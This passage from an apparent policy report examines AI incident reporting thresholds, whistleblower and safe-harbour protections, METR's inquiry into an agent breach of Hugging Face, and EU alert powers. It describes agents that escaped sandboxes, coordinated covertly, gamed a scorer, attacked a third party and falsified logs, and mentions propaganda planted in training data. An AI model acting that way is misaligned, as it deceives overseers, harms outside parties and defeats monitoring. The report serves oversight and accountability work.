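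| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospital stays and deaths | Escalate |
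| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news | Escalate |
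| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked well for incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. The Hugging Face breach happened after the study, but it would probably count as a loss of control and go straight to escalation under criterion 3.

The assessors discarded the ricin plot because nobody knew whether AI had played a part, so it failed the test of cause. The criteria therefore have a milder version of the problem that Arnold and Llerena found in state law. In the school shooting case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the assessors discarded it because AI was a way of detecting the danger and had not caused it. If the allegation is true, a warning existed and did not reach the people who could have acted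 on it, yet a system for AI incidents would have no place to record that failure.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. They suggest exercises with a wider range of participants. Their comparison with the law stops at April 2026.

The study also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. All ten incidents were prominent, and the people who designed the criteria also judged whether the results were right. A harder test would add a few hundred ordinary malfunctions and have people outside the study classify the cases.

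### Why serious problems fall below the threshold

Gomez and colleagues attribute under-detection in current rules to four design features, one of which is *waiting for confirmed harm*. Suppose a chatbot gives someone useful instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer can see the conversation, but not whether the user follows the instructions. By the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent it. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Public health systems treat smallpox this way, escalating after a single case.

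*Judging events one at a time* hides harms that are small individually but serious together. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, a rate of roughly 160,000 a day. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3 on their five-level severity scale, and the images together at 4 or 5. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident and has no rule for adding incidents up. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have a similar weakness, although the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reports under those rules should help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" early. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, does require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

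Grouping incidents solves only part of the problem. When Gomez and colleagues scored the Grok images and the psychological harm against the numbers in their severity scale, neither case reached level 4 in any category, even with incidents grouped. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine different kinds of harm, such as distress and loss of dignity. The "escalate" results for these two cases therefore depended partly on the assessors' judgement that the harm was obviously severe.

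*Legal terms with no clear test* are hard to apply when a reporting deadline is running. An engineer at a developer can't tell from a log whether there has been an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems narrows this to significant interference with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman, and gives examples such as discriminatory hiring software. That helps, but the guidance doesn't say how many rejected applicants would count as large scale.

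Precise thresholds can also miss harm. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars. DORA's thresholds are precise but lower, and include effects on more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users, disruption for more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. A bank can quickly check most of these from its own records.

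The fourth feature is *treating standing conditions as events*. A standing condition is continuing low-level harm across many people, with no single event that marks its start or end. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, since some of its many users would be ill anyway. But if a chatbot made matters slightly worse for a fraction of them, there would be no date from which to count a 15-day deadline.

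Reporting rules built around events handle constant cross-border harm badly. If the harm counts as an incident, a developer would have to report it every day, and officials would soon stop reading the reports, but if it never counts, officials never hear of it.

### Monitoring a rate instead of an event

Banks face a similar problem with card fraud. Some fraud always occurs, so a bank monitors its losses and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose treating standing conditions the same way, by requiring a report when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally.

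In this invented example, a developer's chatbot has 100 million weekly users. Software scans conversations for signs that the chatbot is reinforcing a user's delusions, and over six months it has flagged an average of 50 users per 100,000 each week. The regulator requires the developer to report any week above 60 per 100,000 and any run of four weeks above 55. In week 3 the developer releases a new version of the chatbot.

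| Week | Flagged users per 100,000 | Flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51,000 |
| 2 | 49 | 49,000 |
| 3 (new version) | 56 | 56,000 |
| 4 | 57 | 57,000 |
| 5 | 58 | 58,000 |
| 6 | 57 | 57,000 |

No week exceeds 60, but week 6 is the fourth in a row above 55, so the developer must report. Over those four weeks the software flagged 28,000 more cases than the baseline would predict. Possibly none of them would count as an incident under any current law. The report wouldn't prove that the new version caused the increase, but the developer could test this by rerunning old conversations on both versions and comparing the results.

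This compares a product with its own past, so unlike the disproportionality methods used for medicines, it doesn't need hundreds of similar products. But if the regulator resets the baseline every quarter and moves the limits with it, a rate that climbs by 5% a quarter will double in about three and a half years without crossing either limit. And if the number of users doubles while the rate stays at 50, the developer will flag 100,000 people a week instead of 50,000 and still have nothing to report. A regulator would also need fixed ceilings on the rate and on the total number of people flagged.

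The scanning software can also change. If an upgrade raises the share of real cases it catches from 75% to 90%, the measured rate will rise from 50 to 60 even if the harm hasn't changed. Developers would have to run the old and new software side by side for a while before switching.

A more basic obstacle is that developers haven't agreed what to count. OpenAI has published figures on risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. Anthropic researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, a share that grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The two categories overlap, but nobody can add or compare the results. Gomez and colleagues note that bank regulators could set tolerances for operational losses only after banks had agreed on categories and reported them consistently.

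Developers also lack a shared baseline. Each published figure comes from a single study at one point in time, while a trend requires regular measurement over a long period. Only the developers have the conversations needed to measure one. Unless an outside body sets a common method, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline, and one that started with a high rate of harm would have the most lenient threshold.

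Even a common baseline would show only what is usual, so someone would still have to decide whether 50 in 100,000 is acceptable, and for whom. The same chatbot reply can be harmless to most adults but dangerous to a child or to someone who already has psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, so they could report separate rates for vulnerable groups. Gomez and colleagues want severity scales to account for this vulnerability.

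### Should developers report near misses?

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More broadly, they favour reporting anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or failures of safety measures. They would let an agency revise the list by regulation, since a type of event that is informative to officials in 2026 may be routine by 2028.

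The argument for this rests on what Gomez and colleagues call *detection asymmetry*, meaning that developers can see nearly all the early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. If an AI model injures someone, the victim, a hospital or a journalist may make it public, but if an agent gets out of its sandbox and does no damage, perhaps only the developer will ever know.

Critics reply that broad reporting triggers would overwhelm assessors with trivial reports. The likely volume looks manageable, but someone has to identify the reports that matter. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California sorts such information is one of the early choices that will shape its system for years.

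A more serious objection is that wide triggers could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have 100 escapes in a year. One monitors 90% of its test runs and finds 90, and the other monitors 10% and finds 10. If both obey the law, the careful company looks nine times as dangerous, and its managers might reasonably question spending so much on monitoring. The problem is worse for near misses than for serious harm because nobody else is likely to notice what the company fails to find. The best argument against relying on a duty to report is therefore also that companies can report only what they detect, and some detect much more than others.

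Recent events won't have reassured that manager. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures in August, and California sued the company in November. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't, as long as disclosure remains mostly voluntary.

They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. The minimum standards they propose for risk assessments would also work for monitoring. If every developer had to monitor, say, 90% of its agents' test runs, neither of the two companies could improve its record by failing to monitor. Without such a minimum, a wide reporting trigger could easily make things worse.

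Auditors could test whether a duty to report discourages developers from looking for incidents. They could secretly stage harmless escapes in a sample of each developer's test runs, before and after the duty begins, and count how many the developer catches. If the share falls, the critics are right. Their case would also be stronger if outside researchers started finding more incidents that developers had missed, as happened with the 12 extra websites.

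Investigators could test whether near misses are worth reading by searching the developer's records, after each serious incident, for earlier events that a wide trigger would have covered. At least three such events preceded the Hugging Face breach, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. This favours the wide trigger, but it is one case, chosen because it ended badly. Investigators would also need to know how many similar events led to no serious incident, and how much of the assessors' time those events took.

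The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January won't supply this evidence, because they use California's narrow definition. The voluntary federal channels for near misses could supply some of it if the agencies publish how many reports they receive and how many lead to a fix.

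## Protecting those who report and investigating what they report

A duty to report does little good if the few employees who saw the problem keep quiet. They may fear for their jobs, and the company may fear fines and lawsuits. Four kinds of protection address different obstacles to reporting.

Suppose an engineer sees an agent reach the internet during a test that should have been sealed off. Her manager lets the test continue, so she tells a regulator.

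- *Anonymity* means that the regulator never learns her name. But if only four people saw the logs, her employer may guess it from the details.
- *Confidentiality* means that the regulator knows her name and promises not to reveal it. She still has to trust that nobody leaks it and that no court orders its release.
- *Whistleblower protection* makes it illegal for her employer to punish her for reporting. The employer may do so anyway, and she may then spend years in court without a salary.
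- A *safe harbour*, like the one the FAA offers pilots, limits how far the authorities can use a good-faith report against whoever made it. If her company had reported the event itself, a safe harbour might spare it a fine, but wouldn't stop it from firing her.

These protections can interfere with one another. An engineer who reports anonymously and then loses her job may struggle to prove that her employer knew she had reported anything.

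### What California protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that this group could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The protections leave out contractors, who often do safety testing, and outside evaluators.

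The engineer in the example would have trouble showing a catastrophic risk, because the law sets a high threshold for it. She would do better to report a violation. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who does that, and a large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework. If the framework promises to keep test agents off the internet, she can report a breach of that promise. A company that keeps its framework vague therefore narrows what its staff can safely report.

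She must also choose the right recipient. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. The general law would still protect her if she told that office about a violation.

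An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. That rule helps employees a great deal, because employers rarely write down that they are retaliating. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more to a large developer.

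Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the agents' message board, although some staff did. They could have learned about it through a channel like this, but a report made in late May might not have reached the directors until late August.

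### What the EU protects

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Koivula and Koch write in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, that whistleblowers can go to an authority without telling their employer first. They may go public if nobody takes appropriate action within three months, or sooner if the danger is imminent, though countries apply this part differently.

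From 2 August 2026, the directive covers breaches of the AI Act. Before then, AI staff had protection only if their concern also fell under another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection. Each country applies the directive through its own legislation, and Koivula and Koch warned that some might be late. They also thought it unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reported a risk from a model that a company used only internally.

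The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a developer can submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the office should confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and normally report back within three months. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate, confidential but not anonymous, complaints channel.

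According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), people in California can also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but the directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their contract. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advised on the tool's policies. Most leading developers are American, so the people who know most about frontier models can probably report to the AI Office but can't rely on EU law to protect them if their employer finds out.

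### Bills in Congress

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue for federal protection. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

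Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's rule on proof might not help in such a case, because concerns about a product's effect on children would rarely meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

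The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. They could report security flaws and safety failures to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 the bill was still in committee, where it had been for 13 months.

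Three House members from both parties introduced a broader bill on 9 October 2026, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. The large AI developers should fall under that jurisdiction.

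### The argument for safe harbours

Safe harbours are meant to make companies more willing to disclose safety concerns themselves, whereas whistleblower laws help employees report what their company would rather hide. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose safe harbours for developers, and GovAI recommends a pilot. The argument is that developers hold the evidence, that fear of liability stops them from sharing it, and that protection would bring earlier and franker reports.

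Developers hold most of the evidence. Victims sometimes notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did, but in that case only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that liability deters candour. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its account, and a lawyer who wanted to prove that the attack was foreseeable could start with the chronology in that account. OpenAI published it without any safe harbour, but Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so silence would have looked terrible. A company faces no such pressure when an agent escapes and nobody outside the company notices.

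The idea that protection would bring earlier reports has the least support. Aviation's experience is mostly with individual pilots, who fear losing their licences. A company also fears losing customers and inviting stricter regulation, and a promise not to fine it removes neither worry. Kolt and Brass suggest removing developers' names from damaging reports, but this would work poorly with so few developers. They also suggest having each developer pay a deposit that is returned in stages as it reports in good faith. Protection should therefore start with a trial that measures the number of days between detection and report, before and after the protection begins.

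### What victims and regulators could lose

Fines and lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent accidents. A developer that could escape them by promptly reporting its own accidents might spend less on prevention. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. They suggest running two systems side by side, such as a voluntary one for sharing information and another in which citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

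Separate systems still have to deal with the same facts. Suppose Hugging Face wanted compensation from OpenAI. A safe harbour that blocked all claims would leave the victim to bear its own losses so that the industry could learn from the incident, which is hard to defend. A narrower one would let Hugging Face sue but stop it from using OpenAI's report as evidence. That could still defeat the claim if the report were the only good account of what happened.

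A better rule would protect the report but not the underlying records. A court could still demand the agents' logs and the staff messages of 27 June, but not the company's later analysis of what it should have done differently. Engineers could then write frankly about causes without giving their employer a way to hide evidence. Kolt and Brass also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without them, a safe harbour would protect misleading reports as well as honest ones.

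Lawmakers could also limit the protection to near misses, much as the American aviation scheme excludes accidents. Near misses have no victims at the time, but protecting these reports could deprive later victims of evidence. A report of a near miss in May may be the best proof that a company knew of the danger before someone got hurt in July. The protection looks worth that loss if it leads to more reports and so makes injuries less likely, but not otherwise.

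### How aviation investigates accidents

In aviation, a body other than the airline investigates serious accidents. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Prosecutors and courts may examine the same accident, but in separate proceedings.

The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator's own rules or inspections may have contributed to the accident. The country must preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. It may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

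Countries that registered, operated, designed or manufactured the aircraft may each appoint a representative, who can examine the evidence and comment on the draft report. In the Paris near miss, for example, France led the investigation and Malta was entitled to take part because the airline was Maltese. Investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if possible. Their recommendations are not binding, but a country that receives one must reply within 90 days and explain what action it will take or why it will take none.

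### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The closest the AI field has come to this is an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted.

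About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to generate the codes that would count as success, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have submitted the codes on the first day and passed.

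In at least 96 transcripts, agents made the log show one command while running another. Every case METR found was a small test. The agents' written reasoning about this always concerned fooling the scorer, not people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This weakens the case that the breach met California's test of deceiving the developer, although a false log misleads whoever reads it.

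OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover the first message boards in May, the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards or the adequacy of its response. METR therefore did not examine the decisions that contributed most to the breach, such as continuing the test after the alarm of 27 June. The main account of those decisions is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, though the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings.

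| | Annex 13 | METR's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Usually the country where the accident happened | OpenAI, which invited METR |
| Who sets the scope | The investigating body | OpenAI and METR by agreement, with OpenAI choosing the dates |
| Access to evidence | A legal right | What OpenAI agreed to supply |
| Who can withhold material | Public authorities, under set rules | OpenAI, for anything not already public |
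| What happens to recommendations | Governments must reply within 90 days | OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope |

OpenAI was generous within these limits. METR originally planned to spend two days on site, and at first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much broader set, which led METR to revise its report substantially. METR also said that the report notes any redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. But a less cooperative company could have ended the inquiry after two days, and the public would have had a worse account without knowing it.

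METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It acknowledged that a subtler pressure had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, because a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. An investigator with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about future invitations.

The 1,300 transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments) each, too much for people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied.

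### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI recommended mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's inquiry supports this because it found a lot and much remained outside its scope. The threshold for investigation would have to be far higher than the one for reporting, because three specialists needed six days and a lot of computing to study one week of one incident, and nobody could do that for hundreds of escapes a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency for such work in 2024. An agency could choose a few cases each year and, unlike METR, keep its funding and access whatever it concluded.

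GovAI also wants governments to specify what data developers must preserve. In the breach, system resets wiped parts of many transcripts, and the records METR received did not show when each action took place. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had probably gained the ability to edit it. METR thinks the agents didn't alter much but can't be certain. The list should therefore include a time-stamped copy of agents' actions, kept somewhere that agents can't write to.

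Developers should also keep the model in a form that investigators can run. OpenAI encrypted the main prototype and withdrew it even from its own researchers, which was a sensible precaution but meant that METR couldn't rerun the same task on it to test an explanation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes preserving organisational records as well, such as changes to safeguards and the paths by which staff escalate or approve decisions. Those records would show why a warning went no further. But logs can contain users' private conversations, so the rules would need to limit how long developers keep them and who can read them.

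More reliable ways to tell whose agent did something would have helped Hugging Face most. Labeling each agent's internet traffic might not be enough, because agents that escape their sandbox may escape the label too. In this case the agents used a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented and failed to secure, so the network address would have pointed to the wrong party. A comparison of stolen credentials settled the matter, and a law could require every developer to check a victim's evidence against its own logs within, say, 48 hours. This would work even when the agent had hidden its origin, if the developer had kept the logs.

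Finally, GovAI would require developers to plan fixes, have someone check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry. Outside checks can be too slow to stop a problem from recurring at the same company. OpenAI's agents found a new way out about a day after its tests resumed in July. A regulator would need the power to keep a test suspended until someone had confirmed that the fix dealt with the agents' behaviour as well as the flaw they had used. Lessons shared more slowly can still be useful, because another developer may not run a similar test for months. Governments could borrow Annex 13's 90-day rule and require every developer that receives a recommendation to publish its reply, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

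## The EU scientific panel's power to issue alerts

The EU's scientific panel of 60 outside experts can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model, before the model has harmed anyone. The panel needs no company's permission to do this, whereas METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI allowed it to. The AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert, and it may choose not to.

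### What goes into an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, which reproduces that part of the AI Act, the panel may send an alert when it "has reason to suspect" either of two things:

- A model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

The second ground for an alert is a model's classification. For example, if a developer trained a model above the Act's computing threshold and did not disclose it, the panel could alert the Commission. The Commission could then designate the model as one with systemic risk, which would bring the extra duties of that category, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

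"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, similar to the one for a signal in drug safety. The panel doesn't have to prove the danger or wait for harm to occur, so an alert could cover hazards and near misses that developers don't have to report. But the risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable". A general worry that AI models are getting better at hacking would not be enough, but evidence that a particular model can shut down power grids would be.

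The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself, but it doesn't have to include test results.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows any panel member to start preparing an alert, but a simple majority of the panel's members must approve it before it is sent. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw the alert later.

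Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it closes the alert if it decides not to. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask.

The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information about a developer, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. By contrast, EU bodies that depart from the advice of PRAC, the drug safety committee, must attach a detailed scientific explanation. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on an alert but not when it closes one, so it could close an alert backed by a majority of the panel without telling any national government.

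### From questions to fines

Articles 91, 92 and 93 set out the powers the Commission can use after an alert, and Article 101 covers fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The information is necessary to check compliance or for the panel's work |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to source code if needed | The AI Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the information so far is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk |
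| 93 | Request changes, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

These "requests" have legal force. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a developer that gives misleading answers, denies access to a model or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights in this process.

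The Commission "may" use these powers after an alert, but it does not have to. It can also use them without one, since Article 92 mentions evaluations "in particular following a qualified alert" and not only in that case. In law, an alert adds only a duty on the AI Office to reach a decision, normally within two weeks. That duty could matter a great deal if the office would otherwise have delayed.

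An evaluation could go much further than METR's inquiry at OpenAI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require access to a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can appoint panel members as evaluators without a new selection process, so the experts who raised a concern might test the model themselves.

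Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties such as keeping technical documentation, but not with Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most capable models. The Commission can make the developer of such a model reduce a risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a developer for breaking Article 55, but it must first give the developer at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

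A negotiated outcome may be more likely. Before requesting an evaluation or a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. Christoph thinks this could work well if the promises are specific, but that vague ones would teach developers that the office wants to avoid conflict.

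### The panel's first six months

The Commission appointed the 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country may have more than three. Most work in universities, according to the Commission. Members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI testing group Apollo Research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

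Six weeks after the appointments, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. The meeting also covered AI systems that help build better AI systems, and whether developers can still monitor their newest models.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

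The most valuable part of these requests is the question about every breach of containment. Developers have to report only serious incidents on their own initiative, but a request under Article 91 can also cover escapes that did no damage, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer. However, the Commission sent the requests only after two companies had made their worst cases public.

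The Commission may next open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to show that the break-ins were reportable, though the companies could still argue that the Act exempts research.

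No qualified alert has become public, and the Commission's account of the panel's work in November mentions none. The AI Office apparently sent its questions without one. This suggests that the panel can influence the office informally, at least over widely reported incidents. But it provides little evidence of what would happen if the panel knew of a danger that the AI Office had missed or did not want to pursue.

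### A dangerous model that nobody has released

Suppose an engineer at an American developer tells a panel member, a professor in Vienna, that the company's newest model can break into hospital networks without human help. The company uses the model internally and has no release date for it.

The professor's panel may not have any power over this model. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's guidelines, which also cover training, suggest that the panel does have power. The panel could send an alert and let the AI Office decide, but the company would probably contest whatever the office did next.

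The regulation gives the professor and other panel members no standing access to developers' test results or incident reports. To request documents, she needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 people, and the Commission or the panel's secretariat must have appointed her as rapporteur, the member in charge of a task. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the office approves the request, the Commission sets the company a deadline to reply. The professor might do better to draft an alert based on the engineer's account, since an alert requires only grounds for suspicion.

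An engineer has no official way to bring evidence to the panel. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office's whistleblower tool and its two complaints channels, one of them open to the public, all send reports to the Commission. It is also unclear whether an engineer who confides in a professor has the same legal protection as one who uses the official tool. Three panel members can ask the chair to seek a hearing with outsiders, but the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded, so a hearing is unsuitable for confidential evidence.

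The panel's independence rule makes this harder. Members cannot work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. The rule is sensible, but it excludes many of the people most likely to have seen an unreleased model.

How long the alert would take depends largely on the vote, for which the regulation sets no deadline. The two timelines below are invented, apart from the AI Office's two-week limit.

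| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| The professor drafts the alert | 2 days | 10 days |
| The members vote | 3 days | 21 days |
| The AI Office asks for more information just before its deadline | – | 13 days |
| The panel answers | – | 10 days |
| The AI Office takes its full two weeks to decide | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 19 days | 68 days |

In OpenAI's case, the break-in at Hugging Face began 14 days after the alarm of 27 June. Even the quick timeline would have been too slow unless the AI Office had decided well before its deadline.

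Absent members make the vote harder to win because the regulation requires a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. If 20 of the 60 members don't vote, an alert needs the support of 31 of the other 40, or more than three-quarters of them. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. That would be much faster, but a developer could argue that silence is not the majority decision the regulation requires.

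The public might never hear of the alert. The panel's secretariat must publish the members' names, their declarations of interest and most of the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation does not mention publishing alerts. If the AI Office closed this one, the professor's duty of confidentiality would prevent her from revealing confidential information she had learned through the panel. The hospitals would receive no warning either. A qualified alert is therefore closer to an escalation than to an alert.

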